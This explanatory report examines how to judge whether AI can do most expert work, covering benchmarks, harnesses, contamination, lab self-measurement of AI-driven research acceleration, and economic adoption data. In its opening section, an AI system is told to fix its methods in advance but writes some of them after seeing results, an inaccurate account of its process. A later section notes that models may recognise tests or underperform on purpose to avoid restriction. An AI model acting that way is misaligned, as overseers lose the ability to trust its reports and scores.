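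The research paper Mollick asked for took less than an hour of his time. Fable estimated that company registrations in Colorado rose by about 17% when the state cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick had told it to register its hypothesis and methods in advance, so that it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Instead, it kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. A reader who saw only the finished paper could easily miss this. Mollick says no person has fully checked the results.

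Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn at least 20,000 dollars a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about park and water projects before local governments invited bids. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to produce the first issues, and estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of his MBA students.

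Mollick stopped the project before it had any customers because he worried that it would take their money and give them poor value. The trial therefore tested planning, which takes days, but not the year of selling that would have shown whether the plan was any good. He suspects he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Three hours a week would be 13 hours a month, 39 times what he had asked for.

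## Finding out before release

Mollick could give Claude Fable 5.2 his projects because Anthropic had already released it. A company that wants to know before release whether its system could do most expert non-physical work has to rely on tests, and there is a simple argument that tests can neither confirm this nor rule it out. Expert work includes projects that last months, and any test covers only a sample of it. The sample also differs from the rest because test makers need tasks they can hand over in a file and mark afterwards.

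### Samples of expert work

How much a test has to cover depends on the definition. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's wording, one clear failure disproves the claim, but confirming it would require tests in every non-physical occupation. Under METR's "vast majority" wording, a failure in one occupation is only weak evidence against the claim.

People who announce AGI often don't say which definition they mean. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. Within days, OpenAI also disclosed a proposed solution to a famous mathematics problem, but it came from a different, more capable internal model, so it is not evidence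 of what Astra can do.

Sampling is not a serious obstacle in itself. Suppose an evaluator could draw jobs at random from everything that lawyers do. A system that succeeds on 90% of such jobs would complete 29 in a row only about 5% of the time, so a perfect run of 29 is good evidence of a rate above 90%. But a system with a true rate of 95% would pass this test only 23% of the time. A test that passes the 95% system four times in five, and the 90% system only one time in twenty, needs about 180 jobs. GDPval has five public tasks for each occupation. Testing 180 in every occupation would be expensive but not impossible.

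Nobody can draw the jobs at random. Evaluators leave out work that depends on clients and colleagues, which probably makes systems look better than they are. METR notes that benchmark developers mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could make the same systems look worse. A bigger sample would make the result more precise but wouldn't reduce either error.

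The conclusion is therefore too strong in one direction, because test results can be good evidence against the claim. Fable 5.2 failed nearly six in ten of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which is good evidence that it doesn't match professionals across those trades, unless something about the test held it back. Confirming the claim takes much more evidence, because success in one field is only weak evidence of success in others.

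### How a harness can hide ability

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to get a model's best performance. If elicitation is poor, the model fails for reasons unrelated to its skill, such as a small budget, a missing program or a harness that loses the model's notes. The evaluator sees the low score but may not see the cause.

The clearest case is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small two-dimensional games that come without instructions. A player must explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how few actions the player takes compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses and six settings for how much the model reasons.

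| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and shortens long conversations into summaries, a step called compaction. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

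OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much this matters, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again before each move. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the two settings raised Sol from about a quarter of the human level to four-fifths.

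ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is a sensible rule for comparing models, but the adapter result is more relevant to the economic claim, because an employer would buy the model together with the memory features that the standard harness forbids.

A competent evaluator who used only the standard harness at maximum effort would have spent $26,098 and missed more than a third of what Astra could do. The 99.9% run cost less, at $18,817, so a bigger budget doesn't explain the difference.

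A low score is therefore a lower limit on ability, and no evaluator can prove that a better harness doesn't exist. But a score becomes much more credible as a measure of the model if it barely changes after several improvements to the test conditions, as happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on the Remote Labor Index.

### The same name on different tests

Comparing scores from different test conditions can also mislead readers. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9%, which came from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. That makes Astra's score look almost 13 times as high as Sol's. With both on the standard harness, it was eight times as high, which is still a very large gain.

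Reported scores differ on other benchmarks too. OpenAI reports 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, while the benchmark's own v1.1 ranking lists it at 42.6%. OpenAI reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, while Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 69% on its own implementation. Different versions, harnesses or scoring rules may explain the gaps, so a percentage is hard to interpret without those details.

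Developers can also take elicitation too far. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score was 98.6% in a draft of OpenAI's announcement and 99.9% in the published version. ARC Prize's results include both scores, for maximum and high effort respectively. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy attribute the shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes and reporting the best result.

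The difference here is about one point and changes nothing, but it would matter more on a noisier test. If a model's true score is 60% and single runs vary with a standard deviation of three points, the best of six runs will score almost 64% on average.

### Answers the model has already seen

SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of programming ability for two years. Its 500 problems come from real bugs in public software projects. The model gets a description of the bug and the code from before it was fixed, and it passes if its own fix satisfies tests it can't see.

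OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for fixes to bugs that the description left out.

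OpenAI also had GPT-5 try to get three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to reveal the test's contents over up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the code word for word. In another case, GPT-5.2 had to guess a parameter that only the hidden tests mentioned, and its reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes.

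Faulty problems lower a score, while memorized solutions raise it. If nobody could honestly solve the 82 faulty problems, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems the company considered almost impossible. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 problems, and 31 of those passes come from the faulty ones. Its score is 80%, but it has solved 369 of the 418 sound problems, or 88%. The 80% understates its results on the sound problems and includes 31 passes that may come only from memory. Memory may have helped on the sound problems too, and we can't tell from the score by how much.

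OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a mostly automated review flagged 200 of these tasks as broken and a review by engineers flagged 249, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

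On either count, fewer than 80.3% of the tasks were sound, so between 8 and 14 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some of those tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete repair could pass. But even if every broken task had gone from fail to pass, that would explain at most 34 points of the 57-point rise.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that models were copying solutions from the projects' version history, where the original fixes were still stored. Evaluators have to decide how to count such runs, as METR does with cheating on its long tasks.

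### Practice on anything a program can mark

Keeping a test secret prevents models from memorising the answers, but their scores can still overstate their abilities because companies can train models on any task that a program can mark. To avoid this, evaluators who use such tasks have to make them more realistic than the ones companies train on, which METR's researcher considers hard.

A model that has practised on thousands of software repairs gains real skill and will also do better on repairs kept secret from it. But this doesn't show that it is equally skilled at work no program can grade, such as advising a client on whether the software is worth repairing.

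Suppose a program could mark half of an occupation's work. A model succeeds at 90% of that half and 40% of the rest, so it can do 65% of the work. After another year of training, it succeeds at 98% and 45%, so it can do 71.5%. On a test made only of work that a program can mark, the model would score 98% and look able to do almost all of the occupation's work.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said so during evaluations. If a model checks its work more carefully when it suspects a test, its score will be better than its everyday performance. A model could also do badly on purpose, for example because a high score would lead its developers to restrict it, and a better harness wouldn't correct for that. It is unclear how much either effect changes scores on professional work. One way to find out would be to compare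 test results with samples of ordinary use, but that is possible only after people have used the system.

### Thresholds for AI that does AI research

AI laboratories already have such records for one profession, AI research. They watch AI's progress at this work closely because AI that speeds up AI research also brings more dangerous systems sooner. Three companies have set thresholds for AI's ability to do this. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

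| Company | Threshold | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which its 2026 reporting compares with a doubling of the pace | Trends in benchmark scores, internal monitoring and staff surveys |
| OpenAI, "High" | Help equal to giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer | Comparison with what researchers could do in 2024 |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Fully automated AI research | An agent that outdoes human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
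| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past because of AI | The company's record of progress |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI that can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | A system that replaces such a team |

Automation thresholds concern what a system can do. Google DeepMind's version is close to METR's definition of AGI applied to a single profession, with a limit on cost. Acceleration thresholds concern the effect of using a system, so nobody can tell whether one has been crossed until staff have worked with the system for some time. A company can find this out before it sells the system, but only by using the system internally first.

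Evaluators can't replace that experience with public tests. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. On one of them, which asks a model to reproduce the results of a published paper, scores rose from about 20% to saturation in 15 months.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, level 0 means no AI involvement. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it needs no human help.

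In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at varying degrees of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI rate AI's work and the lack of a standard method for comparing figures across companies.

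If Claude's 26% took people no time and nothing else changed, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast, by the formula 1/(1 − s). The true gain from that part is smaller because supervision takes time. To double the pace, Claude would also have to cut the time people spend on the other 74% by about a third. A 26% share is therefore consistent with Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2".

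The company's evidence for that kind of statement had already drawn criticism. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied on mostly private evidence from research test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff. METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The survey's faults included a small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get accurate estimates from people of how much AI helps them.

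### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system does not have to work unaided to qualify, and OpenAI's staff still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

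By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every day of human labour. This measures how much staff use agents rather than how much they benefit from them. The data on results are weaker, because an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at researchers' requests, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The definition includes tasks of a few days, so these figures only indirectly support the claim about the longest tasks.

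Some of OpenAI's evidence is harder to inflate because it concerns things people have stopped doing or do less often. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and one team has ended its troubleshooting office hours. These changes don't show that research as a whole is faster. OpenAI notes that computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate may come to limit its speed.

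OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. High-level planning is still a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents write.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's records and interviewed its employees from mid-August to late October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models roughly twice as fast as before.

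The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on the company's own version of a combined benchmark index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

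The estimate is fragile. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it has the same errors that make models look too strong. If faster training on gradable tasks causes part of the rise, the index will overstate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at other tasks.

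Staff who used the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, a far higher figure. Both figures could be right, because if AI made people 12 times as fast at 55% of the work and left the rest unchanged, research would go twice as fast. Kwa, a METR researcher who writes that some colleagues disagree with him, applies the same bottleneck reasoning to faster coding. The staff figure may also be too high, given METR's doubts about such surveys.

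The outside check still changed what the public knew. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the private version of its August report that it was "plausible" the company had exceeded an acceleration factor of 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

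Nobody can say for certain from these data whether the true factor is above 2. Treating METR's interval as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives a chance between 37% and 56%, depending on whether the curve centres on the estimate of 1.9 or on the middle of the interval. A precise threshold doesn't help much when the measurement is this rough, and the company that measures also decides how to act on the result.

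METR's independence has limits too. It takes no payment for its evaluations, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that AI companies give it access to, and free use of, their models. METR worked from data Anthropic supplied, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still disclose when its conclusions depended on redacted material.

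ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The reason is fair, though readers then have to trust both Anthropic and METR.

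### What a laboratory's own use can't show

Internal use gives a laboratory early knowledge that no benchmark provides. As thezvi points out, the acceleration is visible only when the data include unreleased models, and Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Its staff used such models on real projects, with unclear requests and colleagues who change their minds, before the public could buy them. They could also see what the work cost and how often a person had to step in.

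However, conditions for using AI are unusually favourable in AI research. Much of the work is programming, and experiments often show within hours whether an idea worked. The users are among the most skilled in the world, have large budgets and can ask the people who built the model for help. OpenAI's median researcher uses more than 600 dollars' worth of AI a day at public prices, or about 150,000 dollars over a working year. The daily amount is more than three times the cost of employing a bookkeeper at 200 dollars a day.

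Success there would support predictions about software engineering and data analysis, but it would be much weaker evidence about the work of a lawyer who advises a frightened client or a manager who has to keep a supplier from leaving. The laboratory's staff don't do that work, and most of them couldn't tell good advice from bad.

Companies can get some evidence about other professions by giving outside firms early access. OpenAI's announcement of Astra quoted the head of applied research at Harvey, a legal software company, praising how the model handled legal work in early testing. Praise from one customer chosen by the seller is weak evidence. To learn as much about how the system performs in law as it knows about how it performs in research, a laboratory would need several law firms to use the unreleased system on live cases for months and record every failure. The firms' clients would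 then depend on the system's work before anyone knew it was good enough.

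## What use in the economy shows

Once an AI system is on sale, thousands of firms can try it on their own work, and statisticians can measure how they use it. Some sceptics therefore give laboratory tests little weight. They argue that if AI could do most expert work cheaply, firms would use it for that work, and the effect would be visible in figures on output and jobs. They see no such effect and conclude that AI can't do the work.

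The argument needs three premises:

- *Firms notice.* When a system can do a job well enough, the people who pay for that job find out.
- *Firms can switch quickly.* Only the system's ability keeps them from handing the work over.
- *The figures are sensitive.* If firms hand over a lot of work, output or employment changes by an amount that statisticians can detect.

### Whether people notice

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial for METR in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

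The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with AI. If skilled people can misjudge their own speed that badly, a manager who asks them whether AI helps will get an unreliable answer. Firms could then keep paying for tools that slow their staff down, or drop tools that help.

The trial measured how assistance from models that are now old affected people who knew their code unusually well. It provides no evidence on whether AI could have done the tasks alone.

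METR (2026) ran a second trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits were 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20 hours.

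Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take her ten hours by hand. AI cuts three of them to two hours each and the other seven to nine and a half. If she enters all ten in the trial, the measured time saving is 27.5%. If she leaves out the first three because she doesn't want to do them without AI, the measured saving falls to 5%.

METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimate but can't tell by how much. Programmers' reluctance to work without AI is good evidence that they value it, but the first trial showed that people can value a tool that slows them down.

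### How fast firms can switch

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, and Sayash Kapoor reject the second premise. They regard AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity, computers and the internet. In *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, they argue that such technologies took decades to spread because people had to build useful products, train workers, reorganise firms and settle the law. Narayanan's slides in *AI as Normal Technology* divide this process into new methods, products, early adoption and adaptation.

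Liability and regulation slow adoption most where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its maker's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. After that experience, a hospital will test the next tool for longer, even if that one works.

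On this view, missing economic effects are weak evidence about ability. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think it is a "category error" to test in a laboratory whether AI can outperform people at most valuable work, because they see this as a property of the world and not of the AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets it run experiments on people.

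That example concerns permission. A surgeon whose licence isn't valid in a new country still has the ability to operate, and a definition based on feasible automation covers whatever a system could do if people let it. They make a stronger argument about evidence, which is that nobody will know whether AI could automate real work until it has spread everywhere, because no simulation is messy enough. That standard is too strict, since we would learn a great deal from a trial in a few dozen ordinary firms, but such a trial does have to be run.

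AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* best answers the claim that adoption will be slow. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive users set the pace. For example, a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without asking the hospital. The post cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. AI laboratories, which the post considers the most important users, face few of the usual barriers to adoption.

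These percentages count anyone who uses AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. AI Futures Project replies that even a few minutes of use can matter a great deal, for instance when an official asks a chatbot to design a tariff. Such use can be influential, but if AGI is defined by how much work it automates, hours of use have to be counted.

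### A company that tried to double its output

A fast adopter is a better test of the second premise than an average firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company that pays for unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it into the product.

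He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. The median request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

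How much of the rise AI caused is less certain, because developers chose when to start using it. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting with that of coworkers whose AI use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods, which compare developers only with those who hadn't yet started, give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

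The gain did grow, with developers producing about 1.5 times as much three months after they started and twice as much after nine. Neither regulation nor a tight budget held them back, but they still needed most of a year to learn to use the tools well. That is long compared with the time between new model releases, but far less than decades.

Using AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimated gain was 12%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI may be worse at working with old code, or old code may come with old procedures that limit the gain. The study can't separate the effect of the code's age from that of the technology in it.

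The company also changed how it checks work. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. People increasingly approved changes without writing a comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. That is reassuring, but it wouldn't reveal code that works today but is hard to maintain.

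*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study period. People reviewed about 80% of the requests with no sign of AI, and a smaller share as signs of automation increased. In software, at least, firms under pressure have accepted less human checking, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong incentives not to use AI without adequate oversight.

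This evidence covers the use of AI and its effect on output. By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, but people still decided what to build, so the study doesn't show that AI could do an engineer's job.

### More code, few more products

The third premise is that the figures reflect what AI does. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of a gain in one step of the work reaches the finished product. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI today use it privately.

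The table gives the combined effect of three kinds of tool: code completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done.

| What the developer produces | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

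Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, as the bottleneck formula predicts when people still do the later steps. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code does little to make up for a shortage of people's time.

The gain shrinks again when the software reaches the public. The number of new apps has grown quickly on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and less on Google Play. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. A growing share of new apps never attracts even a modest number of users. The apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data.

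AI had therefore transformed one stage of the work but changed almost nothing in the software that people use. The study covers public projects and leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves. It also can't show whether AI is unable to do the later stages or people haven't let it. The company that doubled its output handed much of its reviewing to AI within months, so AI can take over work in at least some of the stages that people do.

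### How long the figures could stay quiet

Suppose a system that can do all non-physical work at expert level goes on sale in January. Each year another 20% of firms adopt it, and each adopter hands over 30% of its non-physical work per year. At the end of the first year, the average adopter has had the system for six months and handed over 15% of its non-physical work. Since 20% of firms have adopted it, AI does 3% of all non-physical work. If non-physical work is about 37% of jobs, the share that people can do from home, AI does about 1% of the economy's work. Employment often changes by more than that in a year for other reasons.

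After three years, AI does 45% of the non-physical work in 60% of firms. That is 27% of all non-physical work and 10% of all work, which is large enough to be obvious.

One year in which the figures show no effect is therefore weak evidence that no such system is on sale, but several such years are strong evidence. Suppose the figures would have an 80% chance of showing no effect for a year if such a system were on sale, and would certainly show none if it weren't. Someone who started with even odds should then move only to 5 to 4 against after one year with no effect. If the chance of three such years were 5%, the odds after three years would be 20 to 1 against. These numbers are invented, but their rough size explains why the argument is strong against models from 2023 and very weak against a model released in September 2026.

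### Counting the firms that use AI

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a questionnaire that asks whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording has changed. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. It then asked about AI in "any of its business functions". By February 2026, about 30% of firms that size said yes, and by early October, 40.7% did. Much of the rise from 12% to 30% in five months came from the change in wording.

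The Bureau changed the wording again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the survey results for all US employers, which show AI use rising from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. The first two surveys after the change found 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new wording seems to have made little difference.

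Other counts are far higher. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports on businesses that pay for AI. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) summarises a US Chamber of Commerce survey, and PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* covers another survey. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 people who had been through the bank's training programme for small businesses.

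| Source | What counts as use | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, tabulated by Kent Applied | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 25% |
| FRED Blog | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half |
| Texas Border Business | A small business says it uses AI | 66% |
| PYMNTS | A small business uses AI at least occasionally | 74% |
| The Tribune | A graduate of the Goldman Sachs programme uses AI | 86% |

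AI can seem to have hardly spread or to be everywhere, depending on whether one quotes 25% or 86%. The low figure counts a two-person garage the same as a bank. *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an article by the AI-assisted news site The Culled Criterion, reports that in a Census working paper 18% of firms used AI but those firms employed 32% of workers.

These figures show that AI is being used, mostly to assist people, but they don't measure how much work it does. In the Goldman Sachs survey, only 18% of the firms that use AI say they have fully integrated it into their main operations. In the working paper, two-thirds of users mainly have AI help with tasks.

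Records from AI companies show how people use AI for work. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business uses of Claude through its programming interface, which lets a firm build Claude into its own software, followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of uses on the Claude website. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) found that work requests fall at weekends, as we would expect if most people use Claude as a helper during their own working day. The fall was smaller in the best-paid occupations. These records cover only one company's customers, who may be keener on AI than most.

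Anthropic has also compared what AI could do in theory with what people use Claude for. In theory, language models could help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs and 90% in office and administrative jobs. Actual use covers less. The theoretical figures come from ratings of task descriptions, not from tests of models doing the tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, so the gap is partly due to limits on AI's ability, not only to firms being slow to adopt it.

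### Jobs

People who look only for layoffs can easily miss AI's effect on employment. In the survey PYMNTS describes, firms were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay somebody off, and six in ten AI users said they produced more without adding staff. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who use AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut staff and 5% had added some. The Chamber of Commerce found that 47% of small businesses say AI is creating jobs. This is probably so much higher than Goldman Sachs's 5% mostly because owners can believe AI is creating jobs without having added any themselves.

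If firms respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer people, the effect should appear first among people looking for their first job. Employment of people in their early twenties might then fall in the occupations most exposed to AI and hold up elsewhere. But most of those occupations can also be done from home, and remote work could cause the same fall without any AI. Firms with remote staff may avoid beginners because they are hard to train over a screen, or may hire them in countries where wages are lower. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would have to compare exposed jobs with unexposed ones that are equally easy to do remotely. If only the exposed jobs lost beginners, AI would be the more likely cause.

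Employment can also rise where AI is heavily used. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better than they do. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. The staff figure doesn't show how well the models read scans, since a hospital that reads scans faster may order more of them, and radiologists do other work too.

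### "Cannot do the work" or "not yet used for it"

Low use looks the same in the totals whatever its cause, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about particular firms and times.

| What to look at | If AI can't do the work | If firms aren't yet using it |
|---|---|---|
| Firms with money, skill and no legal obstacle | They keep people on the hard parts for years | They hand over whole jobs long before other firms |
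| New firms with no staff to retrain | They cost about as much to run as old ones | They undercut old ones |
| A better model arrives and the rules stay the same | Use jumps | Use hardly changes |
| A rule changes and the model stays the same | Use hardly changes | Use jumps |
| Why a person stepped in | To correct a mistake | To sign, approve or open a locked system |

The two rows about change are the most useful, because they vary one cause at a time. Software provides some evidence on the first. Demirer et al. find that the effects of AI tools follow the timing of major model launches, which suggests that ability had been holding developers back. But He et al. couldn't separate the effects of model launches from those of growing experience. When they tested an imaginary launch in August 2025, a month without a real one, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real launches. They had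 two years of detailed records from one company, so national statistics won't separate the two either.

The last row can be checked now. At a tax firm where the law requires a preparer to sign every return that an AI has filled in, employment figures would look the same whether the AI was excellent or useless, but records of corrections would differ. If preparers change two returns in every hundred before they sign, the law is keeping most of them in work. If they change 40, the AI can't do the job. Preparers in a hurry may sign without reading, as the software company's reviewers increasingly did, so somebody also has to prepare a sample of the signed returns again from the clients' documents.

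## Who decides, and what forecasts of the event mean

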